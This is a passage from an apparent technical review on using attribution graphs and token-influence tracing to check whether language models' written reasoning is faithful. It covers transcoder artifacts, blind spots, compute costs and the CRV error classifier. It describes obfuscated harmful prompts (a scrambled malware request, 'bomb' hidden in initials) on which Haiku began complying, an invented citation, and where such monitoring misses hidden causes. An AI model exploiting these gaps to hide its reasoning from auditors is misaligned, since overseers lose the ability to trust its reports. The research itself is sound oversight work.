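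*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated the problem in a hand-built network and also looked for it in Gemma 2 2B. The prompt was the text of the MIT software licence up to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which the model continues with "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed one group of features that promotes any form of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the second group. The features in that graph mostly connected directly back to the first two layers, as if the model were reciting the licence.

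The verb features responded to more than this licence. They were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Inhibiting them in the real model changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the prediction from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing". So a general grammatical mechanism seems to contribute to what looks like pure recall.

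Nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt, and some of the graph's structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The interventions make that less likely for the verb features, but they don't show how the rest of the computation works. A more decisive test would block the link between two layers in the real model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer is only maintaining the same feature, but it should break, as it did in the hand-built network, if the later layer needs the earlier one's result to compute something new.

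Another way to compare mechanisms is to compare Jacobians, which here describe how each number in an MLP's output responds to a small change in each number of its input. Two functions can give the same output for an input and still respond differently when the input changes slightly. In his toy example, Olah added a term to the training loss that penalised such differences:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

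The transcoder then stopped learning a feature for the repeated list, although some of its other features remained slightly distorted.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with those of the model's real MLPs. Features that closely matched single neurons agreed fairly well with the real MLP, while the others agreed much less. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did. These results are a reason not to assume that per-layer transcoders are right when they disagree with cross-layer ones. The features that agreed less may still be real, because Olah expects superposition to blur the real Jacobian. Each neuron also responds to unrelated concepts, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly.

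### Error nodes

Some parts of the computation don't appear in the graph as features. In the malware example, the user asked in scrambled spelling for an office macro that searches for passwords. Error nodes hid the source of Haiku's refusal.

Suppose the model had explained, "I can't help because this macro would steal passwords." That explanation would be faithful if the model had deciphered the request, but false if it had refused because scrambled text often accompanies harmful requests. The graph is consistent with both possibilities, so the test was inconclusive.

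Unusual text is especially likely to cause this problem because transcoders train on more typical text. This matters for audits because the strangest prompts may be the ones most worth checking. An average completeness score can hide the problem if error nodes dominate at the few positions where a written claim needs support, so it is better to check how much of the influence at those positions comes from error nodes.

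### Features that stayed inactive

Graphs also leave out inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. In Haiku, features for the assistant's role activate the "can't answer" features by default. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppresses them and the model answers. If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented person, they stay active and the model declines.

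This matters when a model makes something up. In one case, Haiku invented a paper by a real researcher, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed its tendency to decline. Suppose it had written "I answered because I remember this paper". A graph of the invented title could show which features promoted each word, but it would not show why Haiku answered instead of declining, which is what the explanation is about.

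Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they have to choose them from millions. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. To test a written rationale, researchers could trace a similar prompt on which the model behaves differently. If the model declined a nearly identical question, for example, the features active on that question are good candidates to add.

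An intervention can test whether a feature's absence explains what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to answer before refusing. A "make a bomb" feature that appeared later in the response was not active when the model first wrote the word. When the researchers activated it there, at ten times its later strength, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. This shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but because the activation was so strong, it is weaker evidence that the feature's absence delayed the refusal in the normal run.

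### Why the model attended where it did

The third limitation is that the graph treats attention patterns as frozen, so it can omit the main part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter in the question and to a feature on the tokens after "(B)". It shows that the model copied the letter from the right option, but not how it selected that option.

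Suppose the model had written, "The war ended in 1945, so the answer is B." The graph can't confirm that explanation, because the knowledge that 1945 is correct affected the answer by directing attention. A hint elsewhere in the prompt could also have directed attention to option B, and the resulting graph might look much the same. The hint tests described earlier mostly use multiple-choice questions, so this limitation affects the cases where researchers most want an internal check.

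The graph for the cosine problem likewise didn't show why the model attended to the suggested answer. A written step can therefore match the calculation shown in the graph even if the rationale omits why the model did that calculation.

Interventions with frozen attention have the same limitation. In the bomb example, Haiku eventually refused in a new sentence that began with "However". Lindsey and colleagues switched off features that mark a new sentence. With attention frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued to comply, so freezing attention had hidden the mechanism that mattered most.

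### Attributing attention to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method for explaining attention in terms of features. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. The *query* position is where the model is gathering information, and the *key* position is where the information might come from. Leaving out scaling and normalisation, the score is

score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

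where x(q) and x(k) are the residual streams at the two positions, and W is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights.

Sparse autoencoders can write each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a constant bias b and an error e:

x = Σ over i of aᵢ vᵢ + b + e

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i and vᵢ is its decoder vector. Substituting this for both x(q) and x(k) and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

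contribution of i and j = aᵢ(q) · aⱼ(k) · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

If feature i has an activation of 2 at the query position, feature j has an activation of 3 at the key position, and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Other terms involve the biases and errors. All the terms add up to the score, so a researcher can rank them and examine the largest.

The researcher also needs to know which heads carried the information in a given edge. This is hard with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and pass through a different sequence of heads each time. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route across ten layers can use one of 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, which allows 13¹⁰, or about 138 billion, sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing sparse autoencoders at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes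 through at most one head at a time, and they can calculate that head's share, which they call its *loading*:

loading of head h = a(s) · a(t) · (v(t)ᵀ O(h) V(h) v(s)) · attention(h)

The source feature is s and the target feature is t. V(h) and O(h) are the matrices that determine what head h reads and writes, and attention(h) is its attention weight between the positions of s and t. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be harder to interpret and may apply less well beyond the prompt.

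The researchers applied the method to the World War II question and found that the important heads respond to "correct answer" features on option B. These heads attend somewhat to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on B and added them to A or C, and the model's answer changed accordingly. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war appear to produce the "correct answer" features. This partly supports a rationale that the war ended in 1945, but error nodes obscured the rest of the path.

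The method also found mechanisms that a model's written reasoning could easily misdescribe. Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. Features for numbers separated by 5 interacted with the "5" in the prompt, which increased attention in heads that detect agreement and reduced it in heads that detect disagreement. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku took the more obvious route of working out 23 and comparing it with the number in the question.

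The model used the same heads to judge whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to those heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". So if a chain of thought says "18 plus 5 is 23, which matches", the verdict may be right even if the model didn't make the comparison as described. This matters for long chains of thought, which often include statements that an earlier step has been checked.

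The main limitation of attention attribution is that it explains attention scores rather than the attention pattern. The softmax function divides attention among positions based on all their scores, so the same score can produce very different amounts of attention. With two positions, one with a score of 3 gets 88% of the attention if the other's score is 1, but only 12% if the other's score is 5. A researcher may therefore need to explain why the other position scored low, but the method doesn't yet automatically find the important pairs of features that lowered its score. It can also miss the effects of word order, since some models add position information outside the residual stream, and it has its own error terms.

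Attention heads can also compensate for one another. On a prompt where Haiku had to repeat the name "Aunt Sally", the researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop it from repeating the name. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that some heads start attending to the name when others stop.

One response is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution behind an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the altered model, so they can be used to check a rationale written by the original only if the two models share the relevant mechanism.

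### When the test changes the mechanism

Compensation between heads raises the more general objection that an intervention may cause the model to use a mechanism it wouldn't otherwise have used. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The model added pairs of three-digit numbers step by step in 256 chains of thought with a standard format. The researchers changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next number changed to match.

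Averaged across five steps, this happened only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the line before, it wrote the original answer about half the time. The model may often have ignored its own chain, or it may have relied on the chain until the chain contained an error and then switched to another source.

To separate these explanations, Kang and colleagues controlled the attention patterns while testing the second addition step:

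| Attention patterns during the test | Share of answers that followed the altered digit |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, taken from other runs with altered digits | 14.7% |
| Frozen, taken from other runs without alterations | 73.3% |

When its attention patterns were frozen to those of a normal run, the model usually followed the altered digit. It seldom did when the frozen patterns came from runs with altered digits, so freezing alone did not make the model follow the digit. The model seems to detect the error and move its attention elsewhere. An experiment that changed activations at single layers supports this. The model mostly followed changes made in layers 5 to 19, but not changes made earlier or later. Apparently, it has time to adjust to changes in earlier layers and has already settled on an answer by the later ones.

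The finding is a serious problem for tests that edit a chain of thought, because these tests can make a faithful step look unfaithful. It also raises doubts about interventions on features. Kang and colleagues note that errors can occur in either direction. A backup mechanism can take over and make an important component look irrelevant, or an artificial change can activate a dormant path and make an irrelevant component look important.

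The best reply is that an attribution graph is computed from a normal run, without changing the prompt, the chain or any activation, so the model has no change to adjust to. The intervention comes afterwards as a check, and constrained patching keeps the attention patterns from that same run. This blocks the kind of adjustment that Kang and colleagues found. Their results support this choice, since freezing normal attention patterns revealed that the model relied on the written step.

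Freezing attention answers only part of the objection, because later MLPs can still compensate and strong steering can still activate unusual paths. It also blocks real effects that depend on attention, such as the refusal in the bomb example. A careful researcher would therefore run the intervention both with attention frozen and with it free to change. The path is more credible if the results agree, but if they differ, attention is part of the mechanism and needs its own explanation. It also helps to start with small changes and compare their effects with those of equally large changes to unrelated features.

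### What it means to find nothing

Because of these limitations, finding a path that the written reasoning doesn't disclose is stronger evidence than finding none. If a graph shows that a hidden hint influenced an answer, and changing the hint's features in the real model changes the answer as predicted, a faulty transcoder is unlikely to have produced both results by chance. But if the graph shows no such influence, the hint could still have acted through an error node, a suppressed feature or an attention pattern.

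Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the rationales in a set conceal an important cause, and that a test finds the hidden path in 30% of those cases but falsely reports a hidden path in 2% of the others. A positive result then raises the probability of a concealed cause from 20% to about 79%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 15%. Testing the same token again with the same transcoder would add little, because the second test would probably miss the same things.

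When a graph supports the written account and interventions confirm that the model used the stated step, this is good evidence that the step was part of the computation, but other causes may also have contributed. The case that the account is complete is stronger when the graph leaves little influence unexplained and the researcher has looked for causes that work through attention or suppression.

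Lindsey and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They think their method could help audit models for deception or hidden goals and may sometimes catch a problem, but they see a very significant chance that it would miss the computation that matters. They write that finding nothing wrong would probably provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

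## Why tracing a long chain of thought is expensive

The graphs in the published case studies mostly explain one token after a short prompt. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the text's length. Researchers also have to choose which of those tokens to explain and then read the graphs. This work is in addition to training the transcoders, which a research group does once per model.

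### How the cost grows with length

Suppose 100 features are active at each token position, the order of magnitude Ameisen and colleagues give for their replacement models. A text of 100 tokens then has 10,000 feature nodes. Edges run only from a lower layer to a higher one, so any two nodes can share at most one edge, and N nodes allow at most about N²/2 edges. Each edge weight takes four bytes to store.

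| Length of text | Feature nodes | Possible edges, at most | Storage | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10,000 | 50 million | 0.2 GB | 10,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 5 billion | 20 GB | 100,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 2,000 GB | 1,000,000 |

These figures illustrate the size of an unpruned graph rather than measure it, and they leave out token and error nodes. They are upper limits because about half of the pairs can't have an edge. Information never flows backward through the text, so the feature in the lower layer must be at the same position as the other feature or an earlier one. But some models have more active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 per token, so the same calculation for 1,000 tokens gives about 28 billion possible edges and 110 GB.

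Computing time grows similarly. Each feature node needs its own backward pass, so a text ten times as long needs ten times as many passes. Each pass also covers about ten times as many positions, so total work rises about a hundredfold. For very long texts it rises even faster, because the attention computation in each pass grows with the square of the length.

Pruning doesn't avoid this cost, because it can rank nodes only from edges that the software has already computed.

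### What can be reused

A researcher checking a chain of thought will usually want to explain several of its tokens, but most of the computation doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding words to the end of a text doesn't change the computation before them. The feature activations, attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the first 300 positions are the same whether the text stops at position 400 or continues to position 900. An edge weight depends only on these numbers and on trained weights, so the edges among these positions are identical in a graph for token 400 and a graph for token 900.

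In principle, a researcher could compute the edges for the whole chain once and reuse them for every graph. Suppose the chain has 1,000 tokens and the researcher wants to explain 100 of them, spread evenly. Each target has about 500 tokens before it on average, or 50,000 features at 100 per token, so building the graphs separately would take about 5 million backward passes. Computing the edges once would take 100,000 passes for the features and at most 1,000 more for the targets, if each graph includes up to ten candidate tokens.

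The rest of the work has to be repeated for each target. The software must compute new edges into the output nodes and recalculate every node's influence, since features that add 60 and 42 may dominate the graph for "102" but hardly matter for the word "so" that follows it. The graph then has to be pruned again using the new influence scores, and a person has to read the result.

Recalculating influence on a single target need not be slow, because a program can start at the output and work back through the edges once. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published gets the same scores by inverting a matrix with a row for every node, which takes work proportional to the cube of the number of nodes.

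To reuse edges, the researcher has to keep the unpruned table, since a node that is negligible for one target may be important for another. The text also has to stay the same. If the researcher changes a word in the chain or has the model rewrite it from some point, they have to compute new edges for everything after the change.

Little of the work of tracing one chain can be reused for the next, because only the part of an edge that stays at one position has the same weight in every text. The part that passes through attention changes with the attention patterns, and it is often the most important part because a written step usually depends on earlier words.

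The fixed weights are also hard to interpret on their own. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. They checked a sample of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. A stored map of these weights would therefore contain many connections the model doesn't use in practice.

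### Costs that faster computers don't remove

Choosing which tokens to trace takes judgment. A chain of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 possible graphs, one per token, and most would explain punctuation, common words or the second half of a word. In a sentence such as "this approach seems more promising", no single token determines the claim.

An ordinary graph starts from the direction in the residual stream that raises one token's logit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest asking broader questions by starting from a direction that represents a more general action, such as refusing a request, though they note that few researchers have tried this. One graph might then replace several, but the researcher would first have to find such a direction and show that it affects what the model does.

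Reading the graphs may take longer than computing them. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that getting an overall picture of one graph takes one to two hours, so a trained reader would need 20 to 40 hours for a chain of 20 steps with one graph per step. Reusing labels for features that recur would save some of that time, but the reader would still have to check what each feature does at each step.

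The graph for an answer ends at the written tokens the answer draws on. To trace the answer back through five written steps to the question, a researcher has to link several graphs, and also loses information from one step to the next.

Each graph in such a series explains only part of the influence on its target. The cross-layer example from the 18-layer model had a replacement score of 0.61. If five linked graphs each had that score, only about 8% of the influence on the answer would be explained at every step (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). With a score of 0.8, the share would be about 33%.

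The series can also fail because one graph is unreadable. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter. If successes were independent, two linked graphs would both be satisfying only about one time in sixteen. Some texts suit the transcoder better than others, so successes probably cluster and the true rate may be higher. Interventions don't easily make up for an unreadable graph, because the replacement model's errors in predicting their effects build up across layers.

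### What tracing has cost in practice

Tracing a short prompt is quick. Hanna and Ameisen built graphs for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is" to test whether the model wrote "an" because it was already planning to say "accountant". They explored at most the 7,500 most influential features in each graph. Tracing took seconds on the smallest model and a minute or two on the largest.

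The experiments can run on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory, and take about one day on an Nvidia H200, which has around 140 GB. The recommended disk space for the models, transcoders and graphs is 3 terabytes.

These times come from a 14-word prompt, so they can't simply be extended to long chains. Even if length made no difference, tracing every token of a 1,000-token chain separately would take 17 to 33 hours on the 14B model, at one to two minutes per token. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the Qwen models they studied did poorly on more complex planning tasks, including the kind of problem on which Lindsey and colleagues had found Haiku working backward from a suggested answer. The open models that take the least compute to trace may therefore not show the behaviour a researcher wants to study, and few larger open models have transcoders.

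Memory has already limited the tracing of ordinary chains of thought. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* compares its method, CIE-Scorer, with an earlier one, CRV, which also builds attribution graphs of reasoning steps. The comparison used chains written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a single Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. CRV, which traced all token positions, ran out of memory on LogicQA, where each logic question comes with a short passage, and on HLE-Bio, a set of specialist biology questions. It did run on the other two datasets, which were TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

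Full tracing can therefore fail on one large graphics processor even when the model has only 8 billion parameters and isn't a dedicated reasoning model. The same chains might have been traceable with a larger machine, a limit on the number of nodes or a program that moved data out of the processor's memory, so the failure doesn't establish a maximum length for attribution graphs in general.

### Exploring fewer nodes

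The limit of 7,500 features depends on finding the important nodes without tracing all of them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method that builds the graph outward from the output:

1. Compute the edges leading into the output nodes.
2. Estimate which unexplored features have the most influence on the output, given the edges found so far.
3. Compute the edges leading into a batch of those features.
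4. Update the influence estimates and repeat until the graph reaches the chosen size.

In the 1,000-token illustration, this would reduce the number of backward passes for features from 100,000 to 7,500. The explored features would have at most about 28 million edges among themselves, taking up about 0.1 GB. Each pass would still have to cover the text before its feature, so the time would grow with length.

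The method omits whatever is upstream of the unexplored nodes and treats their influence as error. It can also underestimate a feature that acts through many weak paths, because most of those paths may run through unexplored nodes. As with pruning, these omissions matter most when the researcher is looking for a cause with only a small effect.

Limiting the graph to the 7,500 features with the most influence on one token also makes it harder to reuse. A second token is unlikely to have the same 7,500, so tracing it will need new passes. A program could still save the edges it has computed and add to them.

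A useful check is to double the graph's size limit and see whether the main paths change. If they do, the first graph was too small to support a conclusion about the written step.

### Tracing sentence by sentence

A researcher can also divide the chain into sentences and build a separate graph for each. If a chain of 1,000 tokens has 40 sentences of 25 tokens, each sentence has 2,500 features and about 3 million possible edges. The 40 graphs together have 125 million possible edges, compared with 5 billion for one graph of the whole chain. Dividing a chain into k equal parts reduces the number of possible edges by a factor of k.

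The missing edges are those between sentences. Researchers often want to know whether the model used the 60 and 42 from earlier lines when it wrote "the sum is 102", and some of the missing edges would show this.

CIE-Scorer reduces the graphs further by choosing a few tokens in each sentence, based on the model's uncertainty and the effect of replacing a token. It traces back from the last chosen token and keeps only source features at the chosen positions. The graph can't include a feature on an answer key in the prompt, because the key is outside the sentence. The key may still affect features in the graph, but the graph wouldn't identify it as the cause. The method is therefore better suited to summarizing each sentence for a classifier than to showing a person where a number came from.

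### Tracing influence between tokens

Tracing a long chain takes the least computation when the graph leaves out internal features and shows only which earlier words influenced which later ones. Walker and Ewetz (2025) do this in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, with a framework called CAGE. The nodes in a CAGE attribution graph are tokens or whole sentences, not transcoder features as in circuit tracing. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for following influence through a text, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

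CAGE starts with an existing method for scoring how much each earlier part of the text influenced the next part. One such method replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures how far the probability of the later text falls. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then adds up the influence along every path with the formula

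Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A contains the direct influences, I is the identity matrix and Y contains the total influences. This is the same calculation as the influence matrix in circuit tracing, since A(I − A)⁻¹ equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The difference lies in what the rows and columns represent.

Suppose 80% of the influence on an answer comes from a sentence in the chain of thought and 20% comes directly from the first sentence of the question. Half of the influence on the chain-of-thought sentence comes from the first sentence of the question and half from the second. A method that counts only direct influence would give the second sentence of the question no credit. CAGE gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and gives the first 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

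Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into school-level maths problems and checked whether each relevant sentence received a reasonable share of the credit, defined as 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the proportion of relevant sentences in that range rose by 40% on average.

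The largest improvement was 134%, a rise from about 20% of the relevant sentences to 46%, so more than half still received too much or too little credit. Each irrelevant sentence also consisted of the words "Unrelated sentence", which is much easier to ignore than a misleading fact. CAGE also did better in all the deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring sentences first and measure how quickly the original output becomes less likely.

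How much computation CAGE needs depends mainly on the scoring method, which has to be applied to every generated sentence. Explaining a different part of the output then takes only a small matrix calculation. Scoring whole sentences keeps the computation manageable, but if a sentence contains both a correct number and a wrong one, CAGE gives them a single score.

### Tracing a long span in one pass

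*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, a faster method that scores individual tokens. The paper first shows why direct influence is especially misleading for reasoning models. Qwen 3 8B had to find several facts in a long text, and the researchers measured what share of the relevant input tokens ranked in the top 10% by direct influence. The share was 26% when the model answered directly and 9% when it wrote a chain of thought first. Most of the credit went to the model's own recent words.

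The obvious remedy is to trace the important tokens of the chain back in turn, but each one requires a separate calculation. If the chain has M tokens and the whole text has N, the amount of computation is proportional to M × N. Each step also involves vectors with thousands of numbers.

FlashTrace avoids most of the vector calculations. The information that an attention head moves from a source token j to a target token i is

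attention(i, j) × v(j)

where attention(i, j) is a single number, the attention weight, and v(j) is a vector that depends only on the source. To find what the source contributed to a whole span of targets, FlashTrace adds up the attention weights first and then multiplies the vector once:

contribution of j to the span = v(j) × Σ over i of attention(i, j)

It scores this contribution by how much the combined vector for the span would shrink without it.

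Pan and colleagues describe this as reducing the computation from O(M·N) to O(N), but their detailed analysis gives N × (M + D) steps per layer, where D is the length of the vectors. Adding the attention weights still takes M × N steps, but these are simple additions, so the reduction is large. With M = 1,000 target tokens, a text of N = 2,000 tokens and D = 4,096, the older approach needs about 8 billion elementary steps per layer and FlashTrace about 10 million.

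The method then repeats the calculation to trace credit through the chain of thought back to the question. The first pass divides credit for the answer between the question and the chain. The second traces the chain's tokens, weighted by the credit they received in the first, and adds whatever reaches the question to the question's earlier credit. The main experiments use only these two passes, though more are possible. If 90% of the credit stays on the chain in each pass, the first pass assigns 10% to the question and the second adds 9%, which leaves 81% on the chain. The accuracy tests depend mainly on the ranking of the input tokens, so two passes can do well without tracing most of the influence to its origin.

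On a machine with five graphics processors and 400 GB of memory in total, FlashTrace traced a span of 5,000 generated tokens in less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. Memory can still be a problem because the method uses the attention patterns from every layer, and storing them takes space that grows with the square of the text's length. A program can save memory by recomputing them instead.

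The gains in accuracy varied by task. When a model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 75% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, while no other method exceeded 26%. In the hardest retrieval test, it found only 7.5%, about the same as the best alternative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was slightly better than the best alternative on one deletion measure (0.348 against 0.354, lower is better) and somewhat better on another (0.446 against 0.490).

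Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On multi-step questions, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2, and its scores on the two deletion measures were 6% and 10% worse. This loss of accuracy is small, but most chains in this dataset appear to have no more than a few hundred tokens. The speed test on 5,000 tokens doesn't show whether the ranking stays as accurate at that length.

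### What a graph of tokens leaves out

A graph of tokens can help find a cause that the model didn't mention. If a leaked answer key strongly influences the answer but the chain of thought never refers to it, that is a good reason to investigate. Sentence-deletion scores need some caution because the model may work differently when text is missing, as Kang and colleagues found when they altered digits in a chain. FlashTrace avoids this problem by computing its scores from a normal run.

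A graph of tokens is much less useful for checking a claim about method. When Haiku added 36 and 59, both numbers influenced the answer. They would also have done so if the model had carried the 1, as it claimed, so the graph would look much the same in either case. Such a graph would also show that "Dallas" influenced "Austin", but not whether the model had identified Texas as an intermediate step.

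Both methods also miss some kinds of influence. CAGE discards negative scores, so it can't show that one sentence made an answer less likely. FlashTrace adds up the contributions to a whole span, so a source that pushed two target tokens in opposite directions may appear to have had little effect.

One sensible approach is to first trace how tokens influence each other across the whole chain, then build feature graphs only for the few steps where the result is surprising or the written claim is about a method. A 1,000-token chain might then need five feature graphs, which a person could read in a day or two. The first stage may miss a step that used the right words in the wrong way, so it is worth also building feature graphs for a few steps chosen at random.

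## Telling correct steps from incorrect ones by their graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves signatures inside a model that are consistent enough across prompts for a program to detect. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, by a team mostly from Meta, reported the first large experiment of this kind in October 2025. It tested whether the graph of a reasoning step reveals that the step is wrong, a related question that is easier to score.

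Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), the method that ran out of memory on longer chains, uses a program to reduce each graph to a list of numbers. A classifier then learns which numbers tend to go with mistakes, without anyone having to label the features.

### From a graph to a verdict

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking make it harder to study a single step. CRV has four stages:

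1. **Train transcoders.** Each MLP layer gets a per-layer transcoder with 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any token.
2. **Build one graph per step.** The software traces back from the last token of the step and keeps up to 4,096 features.
3. **Summarise the graph.** After pruning the graph to 80% of the total influence, the software computes a fixed set of statistics.
4. **Classify the step.** A gradient-boosting classifier scores how likely the step is to be wrong. It combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

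The statistics come in three families:

- **Whole-graph statistics** include the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy of the prediction.
- **Node statistics** include the average, maximum and spread of the activations, the influence of error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer.
- **Shape statistics** include how densely the nodes are connected, how much influence passes through a few hubs, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

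For arithmetic problems, the researchers removed each family of statistics in turn. Removing the node statistics reduced the classifier's performance most, and removing the shape statistics reduced it least. Their "structural fingerprint" therefore depends more on how strongly features are active than on how they connect, at least for arithmetic.

### Labelling the steps

Training the classifier required many steps marked as right or wrong. The model under study had to write these steps itself, because a graph records the computation of only one network. The researchers generated Boolean expressions, such as "(True and False) or True", and arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, each with up to ten operators. They also used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

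A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, labeled every step as correct or incorrect. For the two generated sets, a program supplied a second label. After each step, the researchers had the model write out the simplified expression, and the program checked whether its value had changed. If the problem is (4 + 2) × 3 and the first step is 4 + 2 = 6, the simplified expression should be 6 × 3, which still equals 18. The researchers kept only the steps where the two labels agreed. GSM8K steps are written in ordinary language, so for those they used only the label from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

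The researchers themselves also labelled about 700 steps from the generated sets. They agreed with the judge 84.1% of the time and with one another 87.3%. Most disagreements came after an earlier mistake in the chain, where a step can do correct arithmetic on a wrong number. To avoid such cases, they discarded everything after the first wrong step. This gives cleaner labels, but a monitor in real use would also have to handle steps that come after a mistake.

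### How well the classifier did

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The baselines use the model's output probabilities or its hidden states, and the best baseline can differ between the two measures.

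| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| False-alarm rate, CRV | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |
| False-alarm rate, best baseline | 88.42% | 63.33% | 86.34% |

CRV did better than every baseline on all three sets, but its false-alarm rates are far too high for it to be used to flag errors. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. CRV would catch 114 of them and also flag about 3,700 correct steps. Out of 10,000 Boolean steps, only about 20 would be wrong. CRV would catch 19 of them and also flag about 7,900 correct steps, which is more than 400 false alarms for each error caught. The Boolean scores are also less certain than the others because the test set contains only about 50 wrong steps.

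A two-dimensional plot of the graph statistics helps explain the false alarms. The incorrect steps form a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones, so many errors come from computations that look much like successful ones. But some regions of the plot contain only correct steps, so CRV may be better at confirming correct steps than at identifying incorrect ones. On arithmetic, the threshold that flags 95% of errors leaves about 63% of the correct steps unflagged.

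At the last token of a step, the model is already predicting what comes next, so a graph built there doesn't directly explain the number in that step. CRV might only be detecting an effect of a mistake the model has just written. For comparison, the researchers also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the new one. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic, still well above the best baseline, and hardly changed on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore present before the mistake appears in the text. Some of this signal may reflect how hard the problem is, although CRV still beat the baselines when the researchers compared expressions with the same number of operators.

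The researchers did not compare CRV with a model that reads the step and checks it. A calculator would find nearly every arithmetic error with very little computation. The scores matter as evidence that attribution graphs contain information about errors, and the researchers describe CRV as a scientific instrument that requires too much computation for routine checking.

### Moving to a different kind of problem

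A signature that holds across prompts should work on problems the classifier wasn't trained on. The researchers trained a classifier on each of the three sets and tested it on the other two, then trained one on all three together. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
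| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
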